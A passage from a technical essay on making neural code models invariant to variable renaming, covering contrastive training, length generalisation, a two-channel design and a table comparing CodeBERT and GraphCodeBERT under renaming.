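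In practice, researchers choose a few useful rewrites and train on them. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* describes contrastive training on programs with renamed variables and programs with `while` loops changed to `for` loops. This can help when invariance to a rewrite is hard to build into an architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will treat the versions alike.

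### Longer inputs and new kinds of problem

A renaming is one-to-one, so it never changes how many different names a formula contains or how long the formula is. Equivariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on five propositions will handle ten. The streams did this well on propositional logic, but the equivariant Sudoku network could process 16×16 puzzles and solved none of them.

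Işık and Li's logic tests also used the same kind of problem as training. The formulae were longer and had more propositions, but the operators occurred in the same proportions. A new operator, such as "exactly two of", would need a new fixed token. Operators have fixed meanings, so the shared vectors that make new variables possible can't represent them.

### Keeping names beside a name-free channel

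Nobody seems to have published a test of an exactly invariant architecture on ordinary source code at the scale of a language model. Ankner and colleagues tested Renamer on imitating a CPU simulator, and the Symbol-Invariant Transformer has been tested only on logic and copying. Chirkova and Troshin trained transformers on real Python and JavaScript with every user-defined name replaced, but their models were small, and they changed the input rather than the architecture.

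A general code model also has to use names for tasks such as summarising code. One possible design has two channels, one that records which places share a variable and another that holds the meaning of the names. The model could predict what a program returns from the first channel alone, so renaming variables would never change that prediction. It could use both channels to write a summary, but renaming could then change the summary, as it could any answer that uses the second channel.

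GraphCodeBERT, which gets information about how values pass between variables but also reads the names, is a partial example. Renaming hurt it less than CodeBERT in code search, but the results for other tasks are mixed:

| Task | Change | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Anonymous names | −5.8 | −7.1 |
| | Misleading names | −9.7 | −10.4 |
| Clone detection, OJClone | All 51 rewrites | −46.8 | −34.4 |
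| Clone detection, Code Jam | All 51 rewrites | −74.2 | −83.1 |

The first two rows come from Shen and colleagues and the last two from Xu and colleagues. The extra information reduced the loss on OJClone but not in the other tests.

A name-free channel gives the network structural information, but training still determines how much the network uses it. In the earlier example, where the name was right 95% of the time and the structure 90%, a network with both a name channel and a name-free channel would still follow the name whenever name and structure conflicted.

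Changing the training data could prevent this. If the software gave random real names to more than one in nine training examples, the name would be right less than 90% of the time, and the network would follow the structure when the two conflicted. It could still use the name to judge how confident to be. But its accuracy on code with ordinary names would fall from 95% to 90%, the same as if it had ignored names.
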